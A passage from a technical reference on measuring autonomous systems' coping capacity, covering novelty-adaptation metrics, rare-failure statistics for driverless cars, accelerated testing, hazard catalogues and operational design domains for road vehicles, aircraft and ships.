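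| University of Massachusetts Amherst | Observed states differ from expected ones | Estimates new values for its simulator, such as those for forces |

The first agent resembles Ashby's thermostat because it reacts only after the outcome has begun to worsen. The others can in principle detect a change before the pole falls, but they also risk reacting to harmless variation, as the underwater vehicle did.

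One of SAIL-ON's measures, *asymptotic performance task improvement* (APTI), compares an agent with a baseline that makes no attempt to detect or adapt to novelty:

APTI = P_agent/(P_agent + P_baseline),

where both performances come from near the end of a trial. A score of 0.5 means that the agent did as well as the baseline.

Pereyda and Holder report results for the easy versions of three changes: wind, balls pushed towards the tip of the pole, and extra balls that appear over time. All four teams' agents had a higher average APTI than the baseline. When Pereyda and Holder calculated the AIQ from the same results, the baseline was no longer last. They take this to mean that some of the adaptive agents may not generalise as well as expected.

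This is encouraging but limited evidence for adaptation. It covers only three easy changes, out of 48 combinations of change and difficulty level. The baseline also received no information about the balls. This helped its training to settle but put it at a disadvantage in two of the three cases, so some of the teams' lead may come from seeing the balls and not from adapting to the change.

APTI can also give a worse performance a better score. If a change has little effect and both agent and baseline finish at 0.9, the APTI is 0.5. If the baseline falls to 0.2 and the agent to 0.4, the APTI is 0.67, even though the agent now keeps the pole up for less than half as long. Because APTI measures performance only relative to the baseline, it doesn't show whether the agent still performs acceptably.

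### Robustness and adaptation

Because APTI uses the end of a trial, it doesn't show what happened just after the change. A system is *robust* if its performance holds when the environment changes, and *adaptive* if its performance drops but then recovers. Two simple ratios separate these:

robustness = performance just after the change ÷ performance before it

recovery = (final performance − performance just after) ÷ (performance before − performance just after)

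Consider two invented robots that each succeed on 90% of attempts before a change:

| | Just after the change | At the end | Robustness | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust robot | 80% | 80% | 0.89 | 0 |
| Adaptive robot | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 1 |

If the adaptive robot improves steadily over its first 20 attempts, it succeeds about 84 times in the first 100, compared with 80 for the robust one. But it fails about eight times in those first 20 attempts, while the robust robot fails about four. If a failure means a dropped parcel, the adaptive robot is probably the better choice. If a failure means hitting a pedestrian, the early failures matter far more than the later improvement.

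Recovery is also undefined for a system whose performance never dropped, so a competition that ranked systems only by recovery could not rank the most robust ones.

Ashby's description of a thermostat sets standards for both robustness and adaptation. The temperature should usually stay between 36°C and 37°C, and if something displaces it by 10 degrees, it should return to that range within a minute. The recovery ratio has no such time limit. An agent that starts to adapt only when its performance drops may meet the adaptation standard, but it can't help a system meet a standard that allows no drop at all.

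## Why are complexity and coping capacity so hard to measure?

Some faults in the measures described so far could be fixed, for instance by finishing the ALFUS scales or agreeing on standard categories of weather. Other problems would affect even a well-designed measure. Complexity and capability are easy to define in terms of each other, an overall score needs weights, serious failures are rare, no list of hazards is complete, and the surroundings change during the measurement. Each of these problems has a partial remedy.

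### Circular definitions

If a delivery robot completes half of its trips in a shopping street, its developer may conclude that the street is complex because the robot often fails there, and later that the robot is capable because it completes half its trips in a complex street. Both conclusions rest on the same 50% success rate, which could come from a poor robot in an easy street or a good robot in a hard one. On a response curve, that rate determines only the difference between ability and difficulty, not the value of either.

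Comparing two robots in two places can test whether difficulty fits a single scale. Suppose robot X succeeds on 90% of its trips in a park and 50% in the street. Its odds of success are 9 to 1 in the park and 1 to 1 in the street, so moving to the street divides its odds by nine. Robot Y succeeds on 50% of its trips in the park, which is odds of 1 to 1. If the street is harder than the park by the same amount for every robot, Y's odds there should be 1 to 9, or success on 10% of its trips. If the developer then tests Y in the street, a result near 10% would support a single scale of difficulty, while 60% would refute it.

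Testing more systems in more environments allows more checks. Four systems in five environments give 20 success rates, but a single scale has only eight free numbers to fit them (four abilities and five difficulties, minus one because only the differences between them matter). That leaves 12 ways the results could contradict the scale. The results for the large and small vehicles at the ditch and the bridge would be enough to contradict it, because each vehicle succeeds where the other fails.

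This only partly removes the circularity, because the measured difficulties still depend on which systems took part. If all the robots in a trial steer by camera, low sun will seem difficult, though it would barely affect a robot that steers by radar. The choice of environments matters too. A set of tests collected from the failures of current systems leaves out everything those systems do well, so it overstates the ability of a new system with different weaknesses.

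Testers can also grade difficulty without looking at failures, as survivability does for obstacle courses. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that scored driving scenes, do this for cars in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In one of their tests, another vehicle cuts in front of the car, and they grade each case by the minimum deceleration the car needs to avoid a collision. Ignoring reaction time, this minimum is v²/(2d) if the car is closing at speed v, the gap is d and the other vehicle holds its speed. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a gap of 20 metres requires 2.5 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. A gap of 5 metres requires 10 metres per second squared, which is about the most tyres can deliver on dry asphalt.

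Liu and colleagues sort the cases into five grades and test only the middle three, since the car has almost nothing to do in trivial cases and cannot avoid a crash in infeasible ones. The tested car's failures don't affect the grades, so a developer can check whether failures become more common as the required braking increases. But the grades cover only braking. Even a gentle cut-in by a flatbed trailer is hard for a car that doesn't recognise the trailer as a vehicle.

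### Weights and rank reversal

Even if the scores for separate conditions are sound, combining them into one number can cause problems. Here are two invented environments, A and B, each with scores between 0 and 1 for weather, traffic and road. A might be a snowy country road, and B a city centre on a fairly clear day.

| | Weather | Traffic | Road | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
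|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.58 |

A is more complex with the first set of weights and B with the second. If traffic and road have equal weights, their ranking reverses when the weight given to weather passes 0.37.

The order can also flip while the weights stay the same. If the scale's maintainers extend it to include hurricanes, so that every existing weather score halves, A's total with the first set of weights becomes 0.375 and B's becomes 0.40. B now ranks as the more complex environment, although neither place has changed.

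No set of weights for environmental factors is neutral, because how much a factor such as weather matters depends on the system. A developer can learn the weights from failures, as Perille and colleagues did for obstacle courses, but those weights depend on which systems failed, so using them to judge how well systems cope is still circular.

The safest remedy is to keep the scores separate and rank two environments only when one scores at least as high as the other on everything. An environment with scores of (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) is more complex than both A and B for any non-negative weights. When the scores conflict, a developer can report how much the ranking depends on the weights. A ranks above B for about 41% of all possible sets of weights, so there is little basis for calling either more complex.

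An overall crash rate can also hide how performance varies with driving conditions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that compared 2,100 crashes of automated and partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones under matched conditions, such as turning. Crashes were less likely for the automated vehicles in most of the matched scenarios, but not all.

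Adding up different kinds of failure loses information too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a driverless car's plan. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four were missed dangers. They find that such coarse logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. Developers therefore need to record the type of each failure and the conditions at the time, because neither can be recovered from a total.

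### Rare failures

Separate figures for each condition require far more data, and data on serious failures is already scarce. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven.

If a car's chance of a fatal failure in any given mile is F, its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, testers need a clean record so long that a car with a rate of exactly F would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

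(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F.

For a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the required distance is 275 million miles without a death. According to Kalra and Paddock, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

A clean record only puts a ceiling on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself to within 20%, testers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 failures. The same formulas give much shorter distances for less serious outcomes:

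| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence | Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

Developers can therefore measure a driverless car's crash rate much sooner than its death rate. But they can't simply infer the death rate from the crash rate, because driverless cars may have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes than human drivers do.

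In a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Ladkin (2025) points to two papers on aerospace systems that made the same argument almost a quarter of a century before the driving calculation. The distances now look more achievable than they did in 2016. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's robotaxis had covered 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026. If nobody had died in 200 million miles, the formula would give 89% confidence that the death rate was below the human average.

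Even 275 million miles without a fatal failure leave rare conditions almost untested. If dense fog is present in 0.1% of those miles, only 275,000 of them test the car in fog. Dividing 3 by 275,000 gives an upper bound on the rate of fatal failures in fog of about 1 in 92,000 miles, whereas the human average across all conditions is about 1 in 92 million. A car could have a fatal failure every 92,000 miles in fog and still match the human average overall, provided it had none elsewhere. Lowering the bound for fog to the human average would take 275 million miles in fog, or 275 billion miles of ordinary driving. Combinations of rare conditions are tested even less, because a second condition that is equally rare and independent of fog would occur together with it in only about 275 of the 275 million miles.

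In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) call the general problem the *curse of rarity*. Dangerous events are so infrequent that most of the data contains very little information about them. The problem gets worse as a system improves. If a developer halves a car's failure rate, measuring the new rate equally well takes twice as many miles.

The curse of rarity differs from the growth in combinations described earlier because it can arise even in a problem with a single variable. Driving involves both difficulties. Liu and Feng (2022) discuss the growth in combinations under its usual name, the curse of dimensionality, in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the paper.

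Rarity also makes training harder. A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters after each batch of examples. Liu and Feng show that if only one example in a million is informative, the variance of these adjustments is at least a million times what it would be without the noise from the other examples. This result depends on simplifying assumptions, which they consider most plausible early in training.

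### Accelerated testing

The main way to deal with the rarity of dangerous events is *accelerated testing*, in which testers make these events more frequent in a simulator and then correct for the change using *importance sampling*. If a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the simulator, they weight each result from that situation by P(x)/q(x).

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens in one encounter in 10,000, and a car crashes in 2% of these cut-ins. Its crash rate is two per million encounters, so 10,000 encounters with realistic traffic would probably produce no crashes. If the simulator makes one encounter in ten a cut-in, 10,000 encounters produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 20 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, each crash is given a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. The estimated rate is then 20 × 0.001/10,000, or two per million. With realistic traffic, it would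 take about ten million encounters to produce 20 crashes.

The correction is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic. If such cut-ins happen three times in 10,000 encounters, the true crash rate is six per million, but the test still gives two per million. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists biases in behaviour, motion and the overall mix of situations among the weaknesses of existing simulators of dangerous driving.

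Long drives cause another difficulty, because the weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights at each step. If another vehicle has 20 chances to behave aggressively, and the simulator raises the probability each time from 0.25 to 0.5, a drive's weight can range from about one millionth to about 3,300. A few drives with very large weights can largely determine the estimate. Liu and Feng give this as the reason most such methods work only for short scenes with few moving objects.

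Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by changing the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, at moments when it could cause a crash. To find those moments, they use a model of human driving in place of the tested car. But a driverless car may also crash where a human would not, and the simulator does little to make those crashes more common. This could matter a great deal, because Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

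In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied their methods to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They report that it had only 6 of 14 basic competencies, such as handling a cut-in, and crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also uncovered previously unknown unsafe situations.

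This result is useful, but it is not a demanding test of acceleration, because at one crash every 332 miles, ordinary simulation would produce 96 crashes in about 32,000 miles. A car that crashes as rarely as a human driver would be a much harder test. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes closer to such a test. Its methods found rare failures in a commercial trucking system where ordinary random simulation found none, although finding a failure is easier than estimating how often it occurs.

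Work on language models provides better evidence about frequencies. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of over 300 rare events in the output of two small models and had independent figures to compare them with. In the settings that were easiest to verify, its method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. However, the randomness came from the models' own choices, and the probability of each choice can be read from the model, which isn't possible for events such as a driver cutting in.

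### Hazards nobody listed

A simulator can't include anything its designers left out, although it can combine what they included in ways nobody foresaw. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call this limitation *ontological uncertainty*, a model's complete ignorance of something relevant. They point out that ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, calls for developers to argue that unknown hazardous conditions are acceptably unlikely but gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. They think some conditions will inevitably remain unknown for complex systems.

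Developers can at least search for hazards systematically. To build a catalogue of road hazards in *Systematizing the Unusual*, Czarnecki (2026) combined words for unusual conditions, such as "unsecured" or "exploding", with things found on or near roads, such as cargo or manholes. Combinations that sound unlikely can be real hazards. New York City's fire department was dispatched for exploding manholes nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018. Czarnecki then searched for public recordings of the hazards, mostly from dashcams, and added others he came across.

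The catalogue has 347 hazardous conditions, with 893 videos and 344 images. Only about 100 came from the first pass, even though the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5 helped to generate candidates. The other 250 or so came from the recordings, which suggests that a list made at a desk leaves out most of what happens on roads. The exact proportion means little because it depends on how finely somebody divides the hazards, such as whether open, burning, flooding and exploding manholes count as one condition or four.

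Czarnecki says the catalogue is still incomplete. It also comes mostly from the United States and Canada and from human drivers, so it may miss things that confuse only a machine.

Statistics can give some idea of what is missing. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 40 kinds appear only once among them, that chance is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. With one unusual event per 1,000 miles, the fleet should meet a new kind about every 250,000 miles. A related formula estimates the minimum number of kinds still unseen as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. If 20 kinds have appeared twice, at least 40²/(2 × 20) = 40 kinds probably remain unseen.

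These estimates require a random sample of what the system encounters. Dashcam recordings aren't random, because people share the most striking events, and Czarnecki warns against inferring real-world frequencies from his collection. Fleet logs are more suitable, but only for events the vehicles detect and for roads like those they have driven on. Neither formula measures how dangerous the unseen hazards are.

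When a list of hazards isn't a random sample, developers can instead compare two independent lists. If one team finds 100 hazards, another finds 150 and 50 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100 × 150/50 = 300. The teams have found 200 between them, so about 100 are missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same hazards, which is likely if they have similar training. The two stages of Czarnecki's search can't serve as independent lists, because he looked for recordings of the hazards he had already listed.

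Because some hazards will always be missed, Burton and McDermid argue that systems need resilience, the ability to absorb events that nobody foresaw. A developer can partly measure resilience by testing the system on changes that outsiders have kept secret, as SAIL-ON did, but the outsiders can only include changes they have thought of.

### Environments that drift and react

An environment may change before anyone finishes measuring it. The fleet of 100 cars drives about 22 million miles a year. If roads, traffic and the cars' own software change so much that only the last two years of evidence remain relevant, the fleet never has more than 44 million useful miles. Even if no one died in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 6.8 per 100 million miles, over six times the human average. Using a shorter period would make the evidence more relevant but the bound looser.

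Burton and McDermid therefore recommend that developers and regulators keep reassessing a system after its release, since an argument for its safety can stop being valid as the environment changes. A falling success rate doesn't by itself show whether the system or its surroundings changed. A developer can tell which changed by keeping an old version of the software and a fixed set of tests. If the old version does worse than it used to on the same streets, they have probably become harder. If the new version does worse than the old one on the fixed tests, the software is at fault.

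Other people's reactions are harder to deal with, because they make the environment depend on the system. Suppose pedestrians step in front of a driverless car on one pass in 1,000, and the car hits one in every 100,000 of them. That is one collision per 100 million passes. If pedestrians learn that the car always tries to stop, and start to step out on one pass in 100, collisions become ten times as frequent, even though the car is as good at stopping as before.

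A system's own behaviour also affects how often it meets difficult situations. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that avoids staying in other drivers' blind spots, so that fewer of them cut in. If one car meets 100 cut-ins in 10,000 miles and handles 99% of them, it fails once on average. If another meets only 20 over the same distance and handles 97%, it fails 0.6 times on average. The second car would score lower on a test of cut-ins even though it fails less often on the road, so a measure of coping capacity has to include how often a system meets difficult situations as well as how well it handles them.

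Many tests can't capture how other road users react to the system being tested. In the cut-in test that Liu and colleagues use, the other vehicle keeps a constant speed whatever the tested car does, which makes the test easier to run on a track. Vehicles in recorded traffic don't react to the tested car either. Salako and Muhammad point out that a safe outcome after a monitor brakes doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Showing that it was necessary requires reconstructing what would have happened without braking, which depends on a model of how other people would have behaved.

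In their second kind of test, Liu and colleagues simulate traffic that responds to the car. Each simulated driver has some probability of overlooking one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, and the researchers adjust the probabilities of different errors until the mix of crashes matches real statistics. This is a clear improvement over a fixed script, but the model is based on ordinary traffic, where people react to human drivers. They may behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel.

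Only real use can show how people respond to a system, so the most sensible remedy is to release it in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a failure-free record supports claims about only a limited period ahead, and further safe operation then justifies a larger release. For example, a million failure-free miles bound the failure rate at 3 per million, so the next 10,000 miles should produce at most 0.03 failures on average if conditions stay the same. Short steps leave less time for conditions to change, but they may still miss reactions that develop only when driverless cars are common, such as pedestrians learning to expect every car to stop.

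## What does an operational design domain specify?

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a system should operate. A developer can specify one even without being able to fully measure what the system can cope with. The usual definition comes from J3016, the standard in which the engineering body SAE International also defines the levels of driving automation. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system or feature "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on the environment, location and time of day, and any traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

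Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that J3016 doesn't define "operating condition" or "restriction", so engineering teams may interpret the same ODD differently. Standards bodies have since tried to prevent this by agreeing on which attributes an ODD should cover and how to write them down.

### Taxonomies and standards

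The main international standard for road vehicles is ISO 34503, which ISO (2023) published in August 2023. It contains a taxonomy (a hierarchical list of attributes) and rules for writing an ODD with it. The taxonomy has three branches, and the 2022 draft, ISO (2022), gives their main headings:

- **Scenery** covers things that don't move, including zones, junctions, and the type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges and surface of the drivable area.
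- **Environmental conditions** cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light and data connections.
- **Dynamic elements** cover other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

Because the last branch includes the vehicle's own speed, an ODD can limit what the system does as well as what its surroundings contain.

The British standards body BSI published its own taxonomy, PAS 1883, in 2020, and this informed the ISO standard. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and leaves out the material that the ISO standard superseded. In April 2025, ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a format for writing ODDs that computers can process (ASAM, 2025). Developers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file and convert between the two. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that a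 Volkswagen engineer has described how the company's autonomous-mobility affiliate uses OpenODD.

In an earlier concept paper, ASAM accepts that no taxonomy can list everything and asks only that an ODD be complete relative to its taxonomy, with a clear boundary for every attribute in it. Developers also have to decide how much detail to include, and Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* reports that no guidance exists on choosing the right level.

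### An ODD for a shuttle

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital:

| Branch | Attribute | Permitted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | One mapped loop of 3 km |
| Scenery | Road surface | Paved, without snow, ice or standing water |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Up to 5 mm per hour |
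| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 150 metres |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Working data link to a control room |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Cars, buses, cyclists and pedestrians |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's speed | Up to 25 km/h on a dry road, 15 km/h in rain |

The table omits temperature. Under what Shakeri calls the *permissive assumption*, the ODD allows any value of an attribute it leaves out, so the shuttle could run at −30°C. Under the opposite, restrictive assumption, the shuttle could not run at any temperature until the developer specified a range. The restrictive assumption is safer because the developer has to consider every attribute in the taxonomy, but it doesn't help with attributes that the taxonomy lacks.

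The table includes pedestrians but not their behaviour. ASAM's concept paper reserves behaviour for *scenarios*, which describe how road users act within the ODD. DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), a French transport ministry document, also recommends leaving specific hazards and the system's responses out of the ODD. Otherwise a car might handle some hazards itself and hand others to the driver, who couldn't be expected to know which ones.

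This keeps the ODD short, but one word can then cover many different situations. A child who runs out from behind a bus is within the shuttle's ODD because the ODD allows pedestrians and buses. Most of the interactions that make a street complex are therefore in the ODD only by implication.

### The ODD and the operational domain

Shakeri describes an operational domain as a set. If each of n attributes has a set of possible values D, the operational domain (OD) contains every combination of them:

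OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ.

In Shakeri (2024), in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs*, the example has three types of road (motorway, regional and rural) and two times of day (day and night), which make six combinations. A developer specifies an ODD with statements about the attributes, and the ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy them:

ODD = {x ∈ OD : x satisfies every statement}.

The statement "road type = motorway" selects two of the six combinations. Adding "time of day = day" leaves one. A short specification can define an infinite ODD, because an attribute such as speed has infinitely many values.

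Shakeri's notation lets developers negate statements and join them with "and". This is enough to express simple conditions such as the shuttle's speed limit in rain, which becomes "not (rain and speed above 15 km/h)", although he leaves conditional statements to future work. Developers still need to check the formal notation against the original wording. In Shakeri's example of a system for motorways without pedestrians, "up to speed of 60 km/h" becomes "speed < 60 km/h", which excludes exactly 60 km/h.

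Shakeri defines the operational domain as every combination that the attributes allow, so an ODD is always a subset of it. ASAM's concept paper and this reference instead use "operational domain" to mean the actual surroundings, so an ODD need not be a subset of it. For instance, a car's ODD might include snow even if its owner only drives it in a desert.

Standards call the surroundings of a particular deployment the *target operational domain*. BSI (2023) notes that this domain may include conditions outside the ODD. Suppose the hospital wants the shuttle to run from 6 am to 10 pm. If December has only eight hours of daylight, half of those 16 hours fall outside the ODD, even in perfect weather.

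### Context and delivered utility

*From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) defines an ODD differently, as a set of pairs (u, c), where c is the context in which a system operates and u is the utility it delivers there. A pair belongs to the ODD if it satisfies the requirements, constraints and context for which the developers built the system.

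Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send data packets by radio. On their scale, interference ranges from 0 dB (mildest) to −30 dB (worst). The network can deliver 30 packets per second when interference is between 0 and −10 dB, but only 10 at −30 dB. A context of −30 dB is therefore inside the ODD if users need 5 packets per second and outside it if they need 30. An ODD that listed only contexts would have to include or exclude −30 dB whatever rate users need, unless it assumed a particular rate.

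The pairs make the required standard explicit, which is useful because coping capacity depends on it. They can also show trade-offs. The sensors need their highest power setting to deliver 5 packets per second at −28 dB, and their batteries then last one to three years. At −5 dB the lowest setting is enough, and the batteries last five to eight years.

Weyns and Andersson also hold that every computing system has an ODD, even if nobody has written it down. On this view, an ODD is more like the system's coping capacity than a statement by the developer. Keeping the two separate is clearer, because a developer can then check whether the system can cope with everything in its stated ODD.

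### When is one ODD more demanding than another?

If one ODD contains every situation in another, it is at least as demanding, because a system that meets a given standard throughout the larger ODD also meets it throughout the smaller one. For example, an ODD of dry motorways by day or night is at least as demanding as one of dry motorways by day only. The two may be equally demanding in practice, since darkness makes little difference to a vehicle that navigates by radar.

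Many pairs of ODDs can't be ranked in this way. For example, one ODD might cover dry motorways by day or night, and another dry city streets by day. Only the first includes darkness and high speeds, and only the second includes pedestrians and busy junctions. Neither contains the other, so containment doesn't show which is more demanding. An ODD that covered both would be at least as demanding as either. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a *partial order*.

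The share of ODD pairs that cannot be ranked, because neither ODD contains the other, can be large. Shakeri's six combinations of road and time allow 63 different ODDs with at least one combination, which form 1,953 pairs. One ODD contains the other in only 602 of these pairs, or 31%. With 20 combinations, one contains the other in less than 1% of pairs. Real ODDs are less arbitrary, and a developer who only adds conditions produces a series in which each ODD contains the previous one. But two companies that start with different kinds of road may never have comparable ODDs.

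ODDs can also be compared only if they cover the same attributes and follow the same rule for conditions they don't mention. If one company's ODD excludes snow and another's doesn't mention it, the second may be broader or just less detailed.

Containment also works for Weyns and Andersson's pairs, and it can then rank systems that operate in the same contexts but deliver different utility. In their example, an upgrade lets the sensor network deliver up to 40 packets per second at interference levels up to −20 dB. The network could already operate at those levels, so a list of contexts wouldn't change, but the set of pairs grows. They describe such an extension as a union:

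ODD after the upgrade = original ODD ∪ added ODD.

The formula assumes that the system can still handle its original ODD after the upgrade. A developer has to check this, because a change to the software may also affect how the system performs in conditions it handled before.

### The developer declares the ODD

Outsiders can't discover a vehicle's complete ODD by testing the vehicle, according to guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group (AVSC, 2020). The manufacturer chooses the ODD as part of the design, and the choice may depend on the technology, the intended use and the business model. AVSC recommends that manufacturers identify the road network, describe its fixed features, identify the operational constraints within it, and then write a description that the public can understand.

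Suppose an independent tester finds that the hospital shuttle drives well at night. This is evidence about its coping capacity, but night remains outside the ODD. The developer may have excluded it because nobody had tested the sensors in the dark, or because the hospital didn't want to pay for a night service. If the shuttle then hits a kerb at noon in light rain, it has failed inside the ODD. The failure is evidence against the developer's claim that the shuttle can handle those conditions, but they remain part of the ODD.

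AVSC's position suits manufacturers, who keep control of the definition, but the argument is sound because tests show what a system does, not what its designers intended. Public authorities can still restrict where and when a vehicle operates, although they may struggle to get a detailed ODD. DGITM warns that describing the hazards a system can handle may reveal its detection abilities, which companies treat as trade secrets.

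### ODD breadth and automation level

The SAE levels describe how the system and a person divide responsibility for driving. At level 3, a person has to be ready to take over when the system signals. At level 4, the system can reach a safe state without help. A system at a lower level can still have the broader ODD. A level 3 feature might work on every motorway in a country, while a level 4 shuttle works only on a 3 km loop.

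Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain* requires the description of any feature to include both its automation level and its ODD, except at level 5, where ISO 34503 treats the ODD as unlimited.

A car with several automated features can have several ODDs, but according to ASAM's concept paper, each feature has only one. For example, a motorway feature that works in fair weather by day and by night has a single ODD that covers both day and night.

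### Detecting and handling an exit

To monitor its ODD, a system measures the current value of each attribute and checks whether the values satisfy the specification. If the shuttle measures 7 mm of rain per hour, the statement about rain is false and the shuttle is outside its ODD.

What happens when a vehicle reaches the end of its ODD depends on whether a driver is available. French traffic law, as DGITM describes it, requires an automated system to ask the driver to take over when its conditions of use no longer hold, or when it expects that they will probably cease to hold during the manoeuvre. This advance warning matters because if the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 60 km/h has to detect the end of its ODD at least 167 metres ahead.

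A system without a driver has to carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which the ISO draft defines as a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. For the shuttle, this might mean pulling over and stopping. If a cloudburst begins without warning, the shuttle has to do this in heavier rain than its ODD allows. The developer therefore has to design the manoeuvre for conditions somewhat beyond the ODD, or set the ODD's rain limit well below what the shuttle can handle.

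Monitoring also has to allow for measurement error. Shakeri identifies this and brief violations of a statement as problems for further work. If the rain gauge can be wrong by 1 mm per hour, the shuttle should stop when the gauge reads 4 mm per hour, because the true figure may be 5. If the reading then hovers around 4, the shuttle could stop and start repeatedly, much as the underwater vehicle kept replanning. One solution is to let the shuttle restart only when the reading has stayed below 3 for several minutes.

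Some attributes are difficult to measure from the vehicle. DGITM says attributes must be observable by the system or by something that supports it, such as roadside equipment. For example, the control room might warn the shuttle of ice ahead. NDS Association's *NDS.Live Specification* (2026) proposes using map data to help vehicles stay within their ODDs. ISO 34503 lists the attributes but does not cover requirements for monitoring them.

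### Aircraft and ships

Road taxonomies omit conditions that matter elsewhere. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, cite bird strikes for aircraft, and salinity and water pressure for underwater vehicles. They propose a taxonomy for land and air that grades conditions from A (ideal) to E (extremely challenging). BSI's *Future flight systems. Operational design domain taxonomy. Specification* (2025) is a separate taxonomy for new kinds of aircraft.

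*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) uses "operational domain" for the specified conditions in which the whole aircraft has to work. An ODD is the part of that domain that engineers allocate to one component. The paper's example starts from a *flight envelope*, the permitted combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed as a multiple of the local speed of sound).

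A component that uses machine learning during take-off has an ODD of speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. The learned model inside it has a smaller ODD that starts at sea level, because there is too little data to train it on take-offs from below sea level. The rest of the component therefore has to recognise these take-offs and keep their data from reaching the model. If heavy cargo aircraft take off at Mach 0.5, the engineers have to exclude them or widen the component's ODD.

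Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" for data that fall inside an ODD only because its description lacks a parameter. In their example, the flight envelope omits air temperature. In warm air, the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, so the model may receive a permitted input and still respond wrongly. Monitoring may not detect this because, as they point out, engineers who could detect the relevant feature would already have included it in the ODD. A monitor on the model's output can catch a wrong response only if it falls outside the permitted range.

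Shipping has adapted the concept for ships whose crew is on board but not always on watch. Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim*, describe the B ZERO project, which aimed to let a ship navigate for eight hours with nobody on the bridge. Their preliminary ODD has 15 factors. It has three states, whereas a road ODD has only two, inside and outside. In the first state the system continues, in the second an officer comes to evaluate the situation, and in the third an officer takes over immediately.

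| Factor | Critical condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | At least 8 Beaufort | Officer takes over |
| Visibility | At most 3 nautical miles | Officer evaluates |
| Roll angle | At least 10° | Officer evaluates |
| Approaching ship to which this ship has to give way | Would pass within 1.5 nautical miles in at most 12 minutes | Officer evaluates |
| Navigation or steering equipment | Failure of any listed system, such as radar or GPS | Officer takes over |

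The ODD includes encounters with other ships, although DGITM recommends leaving such hazards out of road ODDs. Including them is more practical at sea, where an officer may have several minutes to reach the bridge and assess the situation. During an evaluation, the officer can choose one of the system's suggested manoeuvres and leave the system in control.
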